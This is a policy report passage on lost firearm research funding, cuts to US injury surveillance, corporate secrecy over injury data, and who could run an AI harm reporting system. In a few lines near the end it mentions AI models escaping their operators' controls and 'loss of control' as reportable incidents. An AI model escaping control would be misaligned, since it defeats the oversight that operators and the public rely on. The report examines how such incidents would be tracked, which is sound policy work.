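Rapid growth ended in 1996, the year of the Dickey Amendment. The share then changed little for six years before falling by just over half between 2002 and 2011. Such a delay is plausible because Satcher kept some studies going until 1998 and researchers often need several years to finish and publish a study.

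The loss of health funding explains other parts of the pattern less well. The steepest significant fall was in the social and behavioural sciences, at 9.8% a year, while the shorter fall in clinical research was not statistically significant. If lost funding were the whole explanation, clinical research would probably have declined at least as much. Gun homicides also fell sharply during the 1990s, which may have made the subject seem less urgent to researchers and editors.

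The recovery is also hard to explain by the Dickey Amendment alone. It began around 2011, as Congress extended the restriction to the NIH and nine years before the new federal funding. Lott found 121 medical articles in 2013 and 196 in 2014, and only one more paper acknowledged federal funding in 2013 than in 2012. He concludes that private funding drove the growth, although by his own count privately funded papers made up only about a quarter of the increase between 2012 and 2013. Public attention after Sandy Hook probably had a large effect too.

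Lott also reports that only 3.2% of firearm papers from 1992 to 2013 acknowledged federal money, which suggests the CDC's withdrawal can't have directly removed a large share of papers. But a grant can also pay for a data set that other researchers use for years without mentioning the funder, and it can lead a young doctor to specialize in firearm research. In 2016, Betz and colleagues wrote that only a handful of experienced investigators were still working on firearm violence in the United States and that few younger scientists were joining them.

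Other critics compared spending with the number of deaths. The Joint Economic Committee cites a 2017 estimate that gun research received $22 million from 2004 to 2015, and would have received $1.4 billion if federal agencies had funded it in line with other leading causes of death. Lott objects that a dollar does not buy the same benefit in every field, and that disease research may need expensive laboratories. This is a good reason to distrust the $1.4 billion figure, but it does not show that $22 million over 12 years was enough for a problem that killed more than 30,000 Americans a year.

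Lott is right that research did not collapse, and many news stories about a "ban" were wrong. The evidence suggests that research stagnated for a long time and declined in the 2000s. The loss of federal funding probably contributed to the decline, but nobody has separated the effect of lost funding from that of falling crime.

### What the new money paid for

*Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after Congress resumed funding this research. It matches grants from five federal agencies with papers that acknowledged those agencies from 2020 to 2022. The table gives yearly averages.

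| Agency | Papers | Grants | Grant money per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 41.3 | $33.5 million | $0.81 million |
| CDC | 13 | $16.3 million | $1.25 million |
| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | 1 | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| National Science Foundation | 2.5 | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
| National Institute of Justice | 7.3 | $2.1 million | $0.28 million |

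The total is about $53.7 million a year, more than twice the $25 million Congress had set aside, presumably because the agencies also used their general budgets. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, appears to get far more papers per dollar than the health agencies. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because health agencies fund more experiments, which are expensive, but only 5% of the health-funded papers were experiments. Timing may matter more, since the CDC had only just restarted its grants and many of the resulting papers would not have appeared by 2022.

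Health and justice agencies also fund research on different problems. Among papers since 1985, 57% of those with health funding dealt with suicide, compared with 7% of those funded by the National Institute of Justice. For accidental shootings, the figures were 23% and 5%. Suicides account for more than half of American gun deaths, so justice grants could not make up for the missing health research.

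The same data partly support Lott. The number of papers that acknowledged a federal health agency rose from about three a year in 1985–1996 to about nine a year in 1997–2013. Part of this increase may have occurred because authors named their funders more often, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that federal health agencies abandoned the subject completely. The number then reached about 26 a year in 2014–2019 and 63 a year in 2020–2022.

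### What kept going

The National Institute of Justice kept funding gun research throughout the restriction. Foundations also funded research. A group of donors called the Fund for a Safer Future had raised $16 million by late 2013, and in 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, announced a $20 million fund that it hoped would grow to $50 million. Some of the donors' money went to campaigns for stricter gun laws, so private funding did not end suspicions of bias.

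States also funded firearm research. California's legislature approved $5 million in 2016 for a firearm violence research centre, the first with state funding, which opened at the University of California, Davis, in 2017. The NRA opposed it. New Jersey set aside $2 million in 2018.

The CDC never stopped counting gun deaths. Its violent death reporting system, NVDRS, began in 2002 with six states and reached all 50 in 2018. Because NVDRS was not specifically about guns, its staff could keep recording shootings. An online CDC database also provided basic counts of gun deaths and injuries. But the agency did little with the data beyond making them available. Garen Wintemute, who studies gun violence at the University of California, Davis, told The Trace that collecting data is useful but is not research.

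The information that did exist was scattered. Million, Bossaller and Gidakovic (2025), in *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, interviewed 15 people involved in gun violence research, who named 43 different data sources. Nonfatal injuries were especially hard to track because some victims never went to a hospital and some records did not mention a gun. Criminologists had an easier time during the funding gap than public health researchers because they mostly used crime data, which police kept collecting. The sample was small, and the interviewers chose it to show a range of views, but this difference between the fields fits the pattern of funding, since researchers who needed new data had to find another way to pay for it.

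### What carries over to AI

A legislature could restrict research on AI harm in much the same way. Suppose a budget law barred a health agency from "promoting AI regulation", and the agency's records then showed that one model version accounted for most of the self-harm cases linked to a chatbot. The finding would support withdrawing that version, even if nobody at the agency called for it, so a cautious director might delay publication or stop recording model versions.

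Lott's objection to Kellermann was that people in danger may buy guns. Researchers would face a similar objection, since people in distress may turn to chatbots. Dated conversations would help them answer it, but Kellermann's team had no comparable record of what happened in each home.

Gun deaths are easier to count than harms from AI, which weakens the comparison. A doctor can usually recognise a gunshot wound, and a gun death normally leaves a death certificate and a police file. When the CDC stopped funding firearm research, Americans still knew roughly how many people guns killed each year, but they lost much of the work on why those people died and what might have saved them. Hospitals and coroners do not routinely ask about chatbots, so a similar restriction on AI research could leave the country without even a basic count.

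Outside researchers would also have less existing data to fall back on. Lott argues that nearly all social science can manage without grants because it uses data that bodies such as the FBI or the CDC have already collected, but AI companies hold the chatbot logs. The Tiahrt Amendment is a closer parallel than the Dickey Amendment because the gun trace records existed and researchers could not see them. Congress could release those records by changing one clause because a federal agency already had them. To open company logs, it would have to impose a new duty on private firms and protect the users whose conversations the logs contain.

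Delaying research would probably also do more harm with AI than it did with guns. Guns last for decades, so people can still learn something from a 1993 study about the risks of keeping one at home. Companies replace chatbot models within months, and once a company has deleted an old model's logs, researchers can't recover them, even with later funding.

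## How else have surveillance systems been weakened?

American injury surveillance shrank sharply in 2025, although Congress had passed no law against it and continued to fund most of it. For much longer, laws and agency rules have weakened surveillance by letting companies keep injury reports from the public. None of this required a spending rider like the Dickey Amendment, and some of it went unnoticed for years.

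### Cutting the staff but not the budget

In April 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ordered mass layoffs across the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the CDC. The CDC's injury centre lost more than 200 posts, according to NPR's *With CDC injury prevention team gutted*. The layoffs eliminated whole teams, including those working on car crashes, drowning, child maltreatment, brain injuries and falls among older people. They also eliminated the branch that analysed the centre's data and maintained a key database. The teams on suicide and overdose mostly survived but lost technical support. A former CDC scientist, in MedBound Times' *CDC’s Ability to Prevent Injuries Like Drowning, Traumatic Brain Injury And Falls*, estimates that the centre lost over half its staff to layoffs and as many as two-thirds in all.

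The centre had been about to launch a system to track concussions better, but that stopped. WISQARS, the CDC's public website for injury statistics, stayed online. But Sharon Gilmartin, who runs the Safe States Alliance, an association of injury-prevention professionals, told Axios that such systems now existed "in name only" because the people who knew how to run them had gone (*Accidental death data threatened by Trump CDC cuts*, 2025).

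The President's 2026 budget request would have ended the funding for WISQARS too. It listed the injury centre among programmes described as "duplicative, DEI or simply unnecessary". Congress refused, and gave the CDC $761.4 million for injury prevention in 2026, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The centre's budget before the layoffs had been a little over $700 million, so the weakening of injury surveillance did not show up in its funding.

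By August 2026 the CDC had dozens of programmes with money but almost no staff, according to ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026). Congress had given $246 million to the smoking office and $41 million to the Alzheimer's programme, but HHS had laid off the people who ran them or put them on leave. Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) lists drowning prevention as another such programme. Many of these employees were on paid leave and barred from working while lawsuits over the layoffs continued.

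The effect on surveillance is clearest for blood disorders. In a letter to the CDC's new director, the American Society of Hematology (2026) and other groups wrote that 29 of the 32 people in the division responsible for these disorders were on leave. The division runs a data programme on sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Clinics had relied on the programme for information they could not easily get elsewhere, such as whether patients had filled their prescriptions or gone to an emergency department, but this information no longer arrived reliably.

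HHS reversed some of the cuts, restoring jobs at the CDC's institute for workplace safety and at laboratories that test for sexually transmitted diseases. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the CDC sent layoff notices to about 1,300 people and withdrew about 700 of them within a day. The law that ended the shutdown cancelled the remaining layoffs. In January 2026 Congress required HHS to keep enough staff to do the work the law assigns to it, but set no number, so HHS could arguably comply with a handful of people per programme.

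The CDC has been slow to replace the staff it lost. It made 95 hires between January and July 2026, equal to 16.5% of the people it had lost to layoffs, according to a union analysis in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The figure was 34% at the National Institutes of Health, 39% at the FDA and 132% at the agency that runs Medicare. The CDC's percentage implies a loss of only about 576 people (95 ÷ 0.165), but the same story reports that the agency, which once had about 13,000 employees, cut 30% of its workforce. It has therefore probably replaced a much smaller share of everyone who left. The union represents the people who lost their jobs, but its numbers come from federal hiring data that others can check.

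In September, members of both parties wrote to Kennedy asking HHS to address staffing and hiring barriers at the injury centre, according to Safe States Alliance's *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call for Secretary Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026). When ABC News asked about the union's figures in October, HHS replied only that the CDC was delivering on its responsibilities and "strategically hiring".

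HHS has defended the cuts as making government more efficient, and told Axios that it would move some of the injury centre's work to a new body, the Administration for a Healthy America. As of August 2026 that body did not exist, and the House spending bill for 2027 again rejects the reorganisation. Paying specialists to stay at home also seems inefficient. The budget request's other argument, that states can do this work better, is stronger, because most of the CDC's money goes to states and local groups anyway and much of it kept flowing. But states can't easily replace the people who make their figures comparable. If nobody checks that Ohio and Texas code drownings in the same way, a difference between their figures may reflect only their coding.

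The damage was uneven. The National Violent Death Reporting System survived, and Fowler and colleagues still published its 2023 data. Of the existing systems, it is the best suited to tracking deaths after chatbot use.

The 2027 budget for injury prevention is undecided. The President has asked for $588 million, and the House bill would provide $705.8 million.

### Losing a partner

NEISS, CPSC's sample of emergency departments, covered only injuries linked to products for its first 22 years. In 2000, the CDC and CPSC agreed to expand it to all injuries, including assaults, self-harm and car crashes. The resulting All Injury Program recorded about 500,000 cases a year, according to CDC's *About Nonfatal Injury Data*.

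The programme depended on a branch of the CDC that no longer had any staff. On 11 April 2025, hospitals and data contractors were told by email that it was ending "very quickly" and that CPSC lacked the resources to close it in an orderly way. Carrier Management reported that a CPSC spokesperson first told Reuters the CDC had not directed the agency to stop. CPSC then told NPR that it would keep collecting data on products but, because of the CDC's staff cuts, would stop collecting everything else.

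An unnamed source told Reuters that the change would reduce data collection by 20% to 65%. If that applies to the 500,000 yearly cases, it means 100,000 to 325,000 fewer records a year. The range is wide and comes from one person, but even a 20% cut is a large loss for a system that uses a few dozen hospitals to represent thousands.

Nothing suggests that the programme has resumed. In *Modernization or Misstep*, a July commentary for the Consumer Federation of America, Griffin (2026) describes it as shut down. NEISS-R, the planned replacement for NEISS, will not restore the old scope. CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, told the news site Nextgov/FCW, in an article that Route Fifty carried, that fractures from car crashes, for example, would not reach the agency. Yet in July 2026 the CDC page still described the All Injury Program in the present tense. Another HHS page, ODPHP's *National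 Electronic Injury Surveillance System*, listed its data as available from "2001 to present". A researcher could read both pages without learning that collection had ended.

Despite its faults, the programme was the only federal source that showed, close to real time, how and why people were getting hurt without dying, according to NPR. It had reached only 79 of its planned 100 hospitals by 2022, and the CDC itself advised against using it to estimate how many people survive a gunshot. The best defence of the decision by CPSC and the CDC is that other agencies collect some of the same data. The road safety agency NHTSA tracks crashes, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration tracks injuries at work.

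The All Injury Program covered self-harm, which the product-based NEISS mostly leaves out, so it was the natural place to add a question about chatbots. It closed just as the first lawsuits over chatbots and suicide were making hospitals aware of the problem.

NEISS also depends on hospitals that take part voluntarily, and CPSC has strained its relationship with them. The agency overhauled the system early in 2026 without public notice and told hospital executives they had to join, according to KFF Health News. It wanted them to send records with patients' names, addresses and diagnoses to a private contractor, Konza Health. Feldman later told Nextgov/FCW that joining would remain voluntary, according to the Route Fifty article. CPSC said only a small number of hospitals had declined, but would not say how many had agreed.

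The plan should improve coverage and speed, and CPSC says the data reaching it will not identify patients. Its case for collecting names in bulk is weaker, because it needs names and addresses only when it wants to interview someone, which happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Democrats in Congress made this point in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) and asked CPSC to suspend the project. CPSC also intends to work only with hospitals connected to one federal data-sharing network. If those hospitals differ from the rest, the new sample may be larger but less representative.

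### Secrecy in favour of firms

Some systems collect the right information but keep it from the public. In the US, section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act has restricted disclosures about consumer products since 1972. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes anything that would identify a product's maker, it must normally take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair to release, and give the company 15 days to comment. If the company objects, CPSC must warn it again before publishing, and the company can go to court. The rules are stricter for companies' own hazard reports, which CPSC must usually keep secret until the company agrees to a remedy or the agency takes formal action.

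The Rock 'n Play, an inclined baby sleeper that Fisher-Price began selling in 2009, is the best-known case. On 5 April 2019 CPSC and Fisher-Price warned parents about ten deaths, all of babies aged three months or more who had rolled over. Three days later the magazine *Consumer Reports* linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, including some of younger babies. It could do so because CPSC had mistakenly sent it records with the product names left in. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers that week. By 2023 CPSC knew of about 100 deaths.

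CPSC could have named the sleeper earlier under Section 6(b), but the provision gave the company a chance to object and delay at each step. Its defenders argue that raw reports can be wrong, and that a false accusation could ruin a small firm. This argument has some weight, because a grieving parent may name the wrong brand, and some deaths in any popular sleeper will have had other causes. But CPSC has another way to handle the problem on SaferProducts.gov, a public website it has run since 2011, where it posts consumers' reports with the product named. The company normally gets ten working days' notice and can add a reply, and the site warns readers that CPSC does not vouch for the reports. This gives a firm most of the protection it could reasonably ask for, without leaving parents uninformed for months.

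From the late 1990s, the FDA let makers of certain medical devices submit periodic summaries of known problems instead of a separate report for each event. It stored these summaries internally and kept them out of its public database, so injuries and malfunctions could be hidden from the public. Deaths still required individual reports.

In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incident reports had gone into the internal files since 2016. For 2016, the public database had 84 reports of problems with surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body, while the internal one had nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen fewer than one in a hundred of the reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released its records, which covered more than 5.7 million incidents. In 2021 it put surgical staplers under stricter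 rules.

The FDA used summaries for efficiency, because thousands of nearly identical reports about a familiar fault can bury the report of a new one. That is a good reason to use them, and it also applies to chatbots, since a company might otherwise have to report thousands of near misses a week. But it does not explain why the summaries had to be secret. The FDA could have published a quarterly count for each device from the start, at little cost.

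NHTSA publishes individual reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, but lets companies ask it to withhold three pieces of information as confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In 2025 the agency published Waymo's accounts of its crashes, while Tesla had the accounts of its robotaxi crashes in Austin redacted. Readers could see that a Tesla had hit something at a certain speed, but not what led to the crash.

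Tesla argues that the details are trade secrets. Reuters reported in 2025 that the company had opposed a newspaper's lawsuit for crash data, arguing that competitors could use the data to work out how well each version of its software performed. They probably could, but regulators, buyers and other road users need the same information. Publishing a version number would not reveal how the software works, and withholding it mainly hides the product's safety record. Tesla has a somewhat stronger case for withholding the written accounts, which might describe how the software makes decisions, but NHTSA could remove the sensitive sentences and publish the rest.

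### Pressure on the people who publish figures

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American jobs figures, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures had been "rigged" to make him look bad.

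The revision was unusually large, and economists had worried for years that fewer employers and households were answering the bureau's surveys. A month later, the bureau's annual check suggested that it had overcounted jobs by 911,000 in the year to March 2025, which the White House took as vindication. But the bureau routinely revises its figures as late answers come in, and the commissioner does not compile the figures and sees them only when they are nearly final. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the job in his first term, called the firing groundless.

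The administration requested $668 million for the bureau in 2027, 6% less than the $708.5 million Congress provided for 2026. If poor data had been the real concern, the administration would probably have asked for more money to improve the surveys. The House bill would give the bureau $716.5 million, according to COSSA.

The choice of a successor was also contentious. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025, and in January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau. The jobs report continued, but the harm to the bureau is hard to measure. Every future commissioner knows that an unwelcome number can end a career, and investors and employers may start to doubt favourable figures even when they are right.

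In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture cancelled its annual report on how many households struggle to afford food, two months after Congress cut food aid. The department called the report redundant, costly and politicised. Other surveys touch on hunger, but no other source had measured it nationally with the same questions every year since the 1990s. Without the report, it will be hard to tell how the cuts affected hunger.

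COSSA reports that the National Center for Education Statistics has lost most of its staff to layoffs. In June 2025, the center missed the legal deadline for its annual report to Congress. Congress gave it $121.5 million for statistics in 2026. The President has requested $42.2 million for 2027, and the House bill would provide $61 million. The administration presents these cuts as part of closing the Department of Education and returning schools to the states, but a state cannot use its own figures alone to compare its pupils with those elsewhere.

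Injury data have also come under this kind of pressure. Trump fired CPSC's three Democratic commissioners without cause, according to Griffin, and one in five of its career staff left in the first 16 months of his second term. The administration holds that a president may remove such officials at will. Under that arrangement, voters know whom to hold responsible, but a manufacturer with allies in the White House can hope for a less active agency.

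The ODPHP page about the All Injury Program carries a notice that the page "does not reflect reality" and that the administration rejects it. HHS added this wording to pages that a court had ordered it to restore. The notice was aimed mainly at material about gender, not injuries, but people who visit this page to learn how the government counts injuries would still see that the government rejects it.

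### Which failures leave a trace

The table sorts these cases by what an outsider could have seen at the time.

| Mechanism | What outsiders could see | How the harm became known |
|---|---|---|
| Congress adds a rider or removes money | The text of a bill and a recorded vote | Immediately, to anyone who read the bill |
| A president fires the head of an agency | A public announcement | The same day |
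| An agency cancels a report | An announcement, or a missed publication date | Within days |
| A company redacts crash reports | Blank fields, which anyone can count | As soon as NHTSA published the reports |
| A law delays the naming of products | The law, but not the names it holds back | CPSC sent out records by mistake |
| An agency lays off staff but keeps the money | News of the layoffs, alongside a budget that looks healthy | Employees and their union compiled lists |
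| One agency stops its share of a joint system | Almost nothing, since the web pages stayed the same | Someone leaked an email |
| An agency keeps reports in a private file | Nothing, since the public database looked complete | A journalist investigated, about 20 years later |
| Officials avoid a subject out of fear | Nothing | Usually from former officials, if at all |

The hidden FDA files lasted longest because the public database kept growing. The stapler reports in it were genuine, but nobody outside the agency could tell how many were missing. A public list of AI incidents could mislead readers in the same way if companies sent most reports to a confidential channel, as California's law already allows for the most serious incidents.

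## Who should run an AI harm surveillance system?

No existing body could do the whole job, because hospitals and companies each hold part of the evidence and only governments can make them report it. The best way to divide the work depends on whether the system is meant to help people learn from harm or to hold companies accountable for it.

### Learning or accountability

In the invented case described earlier, the companion app Larkwell stopped showing a 16-year-old a crisis-line message before her overdose on 14 October. If an engineer found the cause, the company could explain in a candid report that an update on 5 October switched the message off in long conversations, that a tester noticed on 8 October, and that the team put off the fix until the next release. Other companies could use the report to check their own apps, but the girl's lawyer could also use it to show that the company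 knew about the fault six days before the overdose. If the company expects the lawyer to see the report, it will probably write only that it has resolved an issue with some safety messages.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes legal exposure as a growing problem because the most useful incident reports are also the most valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, similarly argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the companies best able to explain AI failures are the most reluctant to write them down, since courts can order them to hand over the records. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery.

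Accountability has benefits too. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under these laws, possibly because companies became more careful. An operator that promised never to use a report against anyone would give up this deterrent.

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, because the goals usually require opposite designs, and they suggest building separate systems. Surveillance is mainly about learning, but it also needs complete counts, which voluntary reports can't provide. For AI, it would make sense to require companies to report how many cases they find and to protect their accounts of what went wrong.

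### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table applies these to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes voluntary reports from American pilots and other aviation workers, and to the reports that California requires from developers under SB 53.

| Choice | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
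| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Aviation workers, to NASA | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
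| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open to the state |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Safety alerts and a public database without names | State review and a yearly summary |

They then compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine have more than an independent database like AIID. Regulators usually receive compulsory reports, while agencies without the power to punish tend to run voluntary systems for companies and their employees. Regulators can also have a reason not to look for incidents, since a long list of incidents may suggest that the regulator has failed.

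Few of the systems accept reports of both injuries and rights violations. A body designed to count self-harm might therefore be a poor choice for tracking biased hiring programs, which a civil rights or employment agency would probably handle better.

Vague rules caused problems no matter who ran the system. When the road safety agency NHTSA did not clearly specify which defect documents companies had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the fault it had denied.

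### How NASA came to collect pilots' mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when they could start to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at TWA.

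The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over them.

A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a form describing what happened. An analyst reads it and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name and removes other identifying details from the account. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

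The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot sent the report within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities.

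According to Wei and Heim, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports and has revealed hazards that no other source did. Like other voluntary reports, they can't show how often incidents occur, so a similar system for AI could reveal new dangers but could not measure whether chatbots were becoming safer.

A neutral host also doesn't guarantee that people will report. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI may be more like rail than aviation. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost none.

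Another difficulty with copying ASRS is that AI engineers have no licence to lose, so immunity from suspension would be worthless to them. Protection from dismissal would be a better incentive to report.

### Comparing the candidates

The table rates nine kinds of host on five tests. The ratings are rough judgements and assume American law as of late 2026.

| Host | Power to compel reports and usage data | Access to health records | Technical skill | Trust among reporters | Independence |
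|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | Over clinicians, mostly through state law, but not AI companies | Best | Strong on injuries, weak on AI | High among clinicians | Few ties to AI companies, but exposed to politicians |
| Product or sector regulator | Strong for its own products | Some | Strong in its own field | Low among companies it can punish | At risk of capture |
| NIST's AI centre | None | None | Strong on AI | High among companies | Works closely with industry |
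| State office | Strong where state law provides it | Through the state health department | Often thin | Mixed | Separate from Washington, but exposed to local industry |
| Investigation board | Strong, for one event at a time | One case at a time | Can bring in experts | Fairly high, since it cannot punish | High |
| Neutral third party, like NASA | None | None | Depends on the host | Highest | Separate from the regulator, but may depend on it for money |
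| Non-profit or university | None | By agreement with hospitals | Often strong | Fairly high | Depends on its funders |
| Industry body | Only by agreement with members | None | Strongest on AI | High among companies, low among the public | Lowest |
| International organisation | Little | None | Moderate | Fairly high among governments | Separate from any one government |

Health agencies have the best access to patients but would need help with AI. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes an expert who says that health systems still have no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event. That comment is about AI used in medical care, and it would be even harder to detect when a chatbot that a patient used at home contributed to harm.

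The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that sets technical standards, has the opposite strengths. It employs AI specialists and has good relations with companies, largely because it can't regulate them. That also means it could not make them disclose how many people use a chatbot. Its AI centre is also small. Gailmard and colleagues give its 2024 budget as $10 million and describe the centre as understaffed.

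Regulators have the power that NIST lacks, but their authority is usually limited to particular product categories. Federal regulators have reporting rules for driverless cars and medical devices, but no comparable rule for general-purpose chatbots.

The usual model for an investigation board is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone or change the rules, and lawyers cannot use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Companies join its investigations partly to get information about the accident. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress for a similar board. Such a board could work out why one chatbot failed, but someone else would still need to count the cases and spot those worth investigating.

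Non-profits and universities have done this kind of work well. Since 1972, ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical safety, has run a confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology. According to HIT Consultant, ECRI's engineers and clinicians will now investigate reports about AI in the same way, and will issue hazard alerts when a fault could affect other hospitals. A federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988. Gailmard and colleagues describe a project in which academic researchers found side effects of cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed.

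Without legal powers, though, these bodies depend on what others choose to share. McGregor founded AIID hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but writes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped.

An international organisation would do better to run a second layer on top of national systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects a country to have its own national reporting system for nuclear incidents before it joins the agency's international one. The OECD could take the same approach with AI, since it has no authority over hospitals or companies and would depend on its members' data.

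### Who would receive reports under the main proposals?

CSET's proposal has the widest range of reporters. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) call for compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. All would go to an independent external body. Dixon and Frase avoid the hardest political choice by not specifying whether this should be a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. They also want a separate agency to investigate the most significant incidents.

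The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a voluntary hub, probably at NIST, that would accept reports from companies, researchers and the public (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, *Message Incoming*, 2024). Companies that share anonymised versions of their incidents could get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. Croxton and colleagues prefer NIST to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, because they see no reason to think that CISA could handle harms such as discrimination. But the same objection applies to NIST, which has little experience with self-harm or poisonings.

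Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, backs the same hub. Its memo *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, by Robusto, also recommends NIST and adds that creating the hub by law would make people more confident that it will last. Robusto helped write both proposals, so they count as one idea with two sponsors.

The paper by Gailmard and colleagues gives more detail than the Stanford HAI piece by the same authors. They would require reports from the main AI developers and accept voluntary ones from users and other companies. A central office could send each report to the agency for that field, such as the FDA for medical devices, NHTSA for cars or the Federal Trade Commission for consumer matters. Where a suitable system already exists, they would extend it instead of building a new one. For products that already have a regulator, this is the most practical of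 the proposals. But if someone died by suicide after months of conversations with a general chatbot, the central office might not know where to send the report.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a June 2026 bill before the U.S. Congress, would make designated developers report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, with fines of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. Nobody could use a report in court against the company that filed it, but a victim could still sue using evidence found independently. Governments could use the information to respond to a danger but not to regulate the company. Unlike the protection offered by the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), this protection would cover reports of the most serious incidents. The listed incidents include loss of control, stolen models and help with weapons, but not injuries to chatbot users.

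Representative Deborah Ross's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), before the U.S. Congress, would have NIST build a voluntary national database of AI flaws, which a university or research institution could run. For incidents, NIST would only convene experts and assess whether tracking them would be useful and cost-effective. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

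The White House has moved towards having national security agencies run incident reporting. Hoefer reports that in October its AI task force put a senior Department of War official in charge of designing a system for AI companies to use. NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency also published voluntary guidance that includes channels for reporting models that escape their operators' controls. These agencies are reasonable choices for handling such reports, but they would be a bad choice for records like a teenager's conversations about suicide, because patients and families may not hand those over if an intelligence agency could read them.

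McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents because collecting data on them is politically easier and the methods already exist. But if governments stop there, an agency could spend years building a good database of hacked and escaped models without recording any injuries to users.

### One central body or several linked ones?

The main argument for a single body is that many products may use the same model. Suppose a hospital tool, a companion app and a car's voice assistant all use one model, but a different agency monitors each product. Each agency normally gets two reports a year, and this year each gets four. An agency would get four or more by chance in about 14% of years, so none of them has much reason to worry. A single body would see 12 reports instead of the usual six, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about 2% of years.

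A single body would also be easier for the public to find, and it could make everyone use the same definitions. It would avoid the gap in the European Union, where nobody combines the national reports.

The argument for using several bodies is that reporters and expertise are already spread out. A pilot, a nurse and a parent will not look for the same form or trust the same agency. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Pesticide reporting in the United States involves farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories, most state governments and several federal agencies, and the local systems pass information to the national ones. A new central body would also take years to match NHTSA's knowledge of cars.

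Splitting surveillance among several bodies works badly when nobody coordinates them. The usual example is American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

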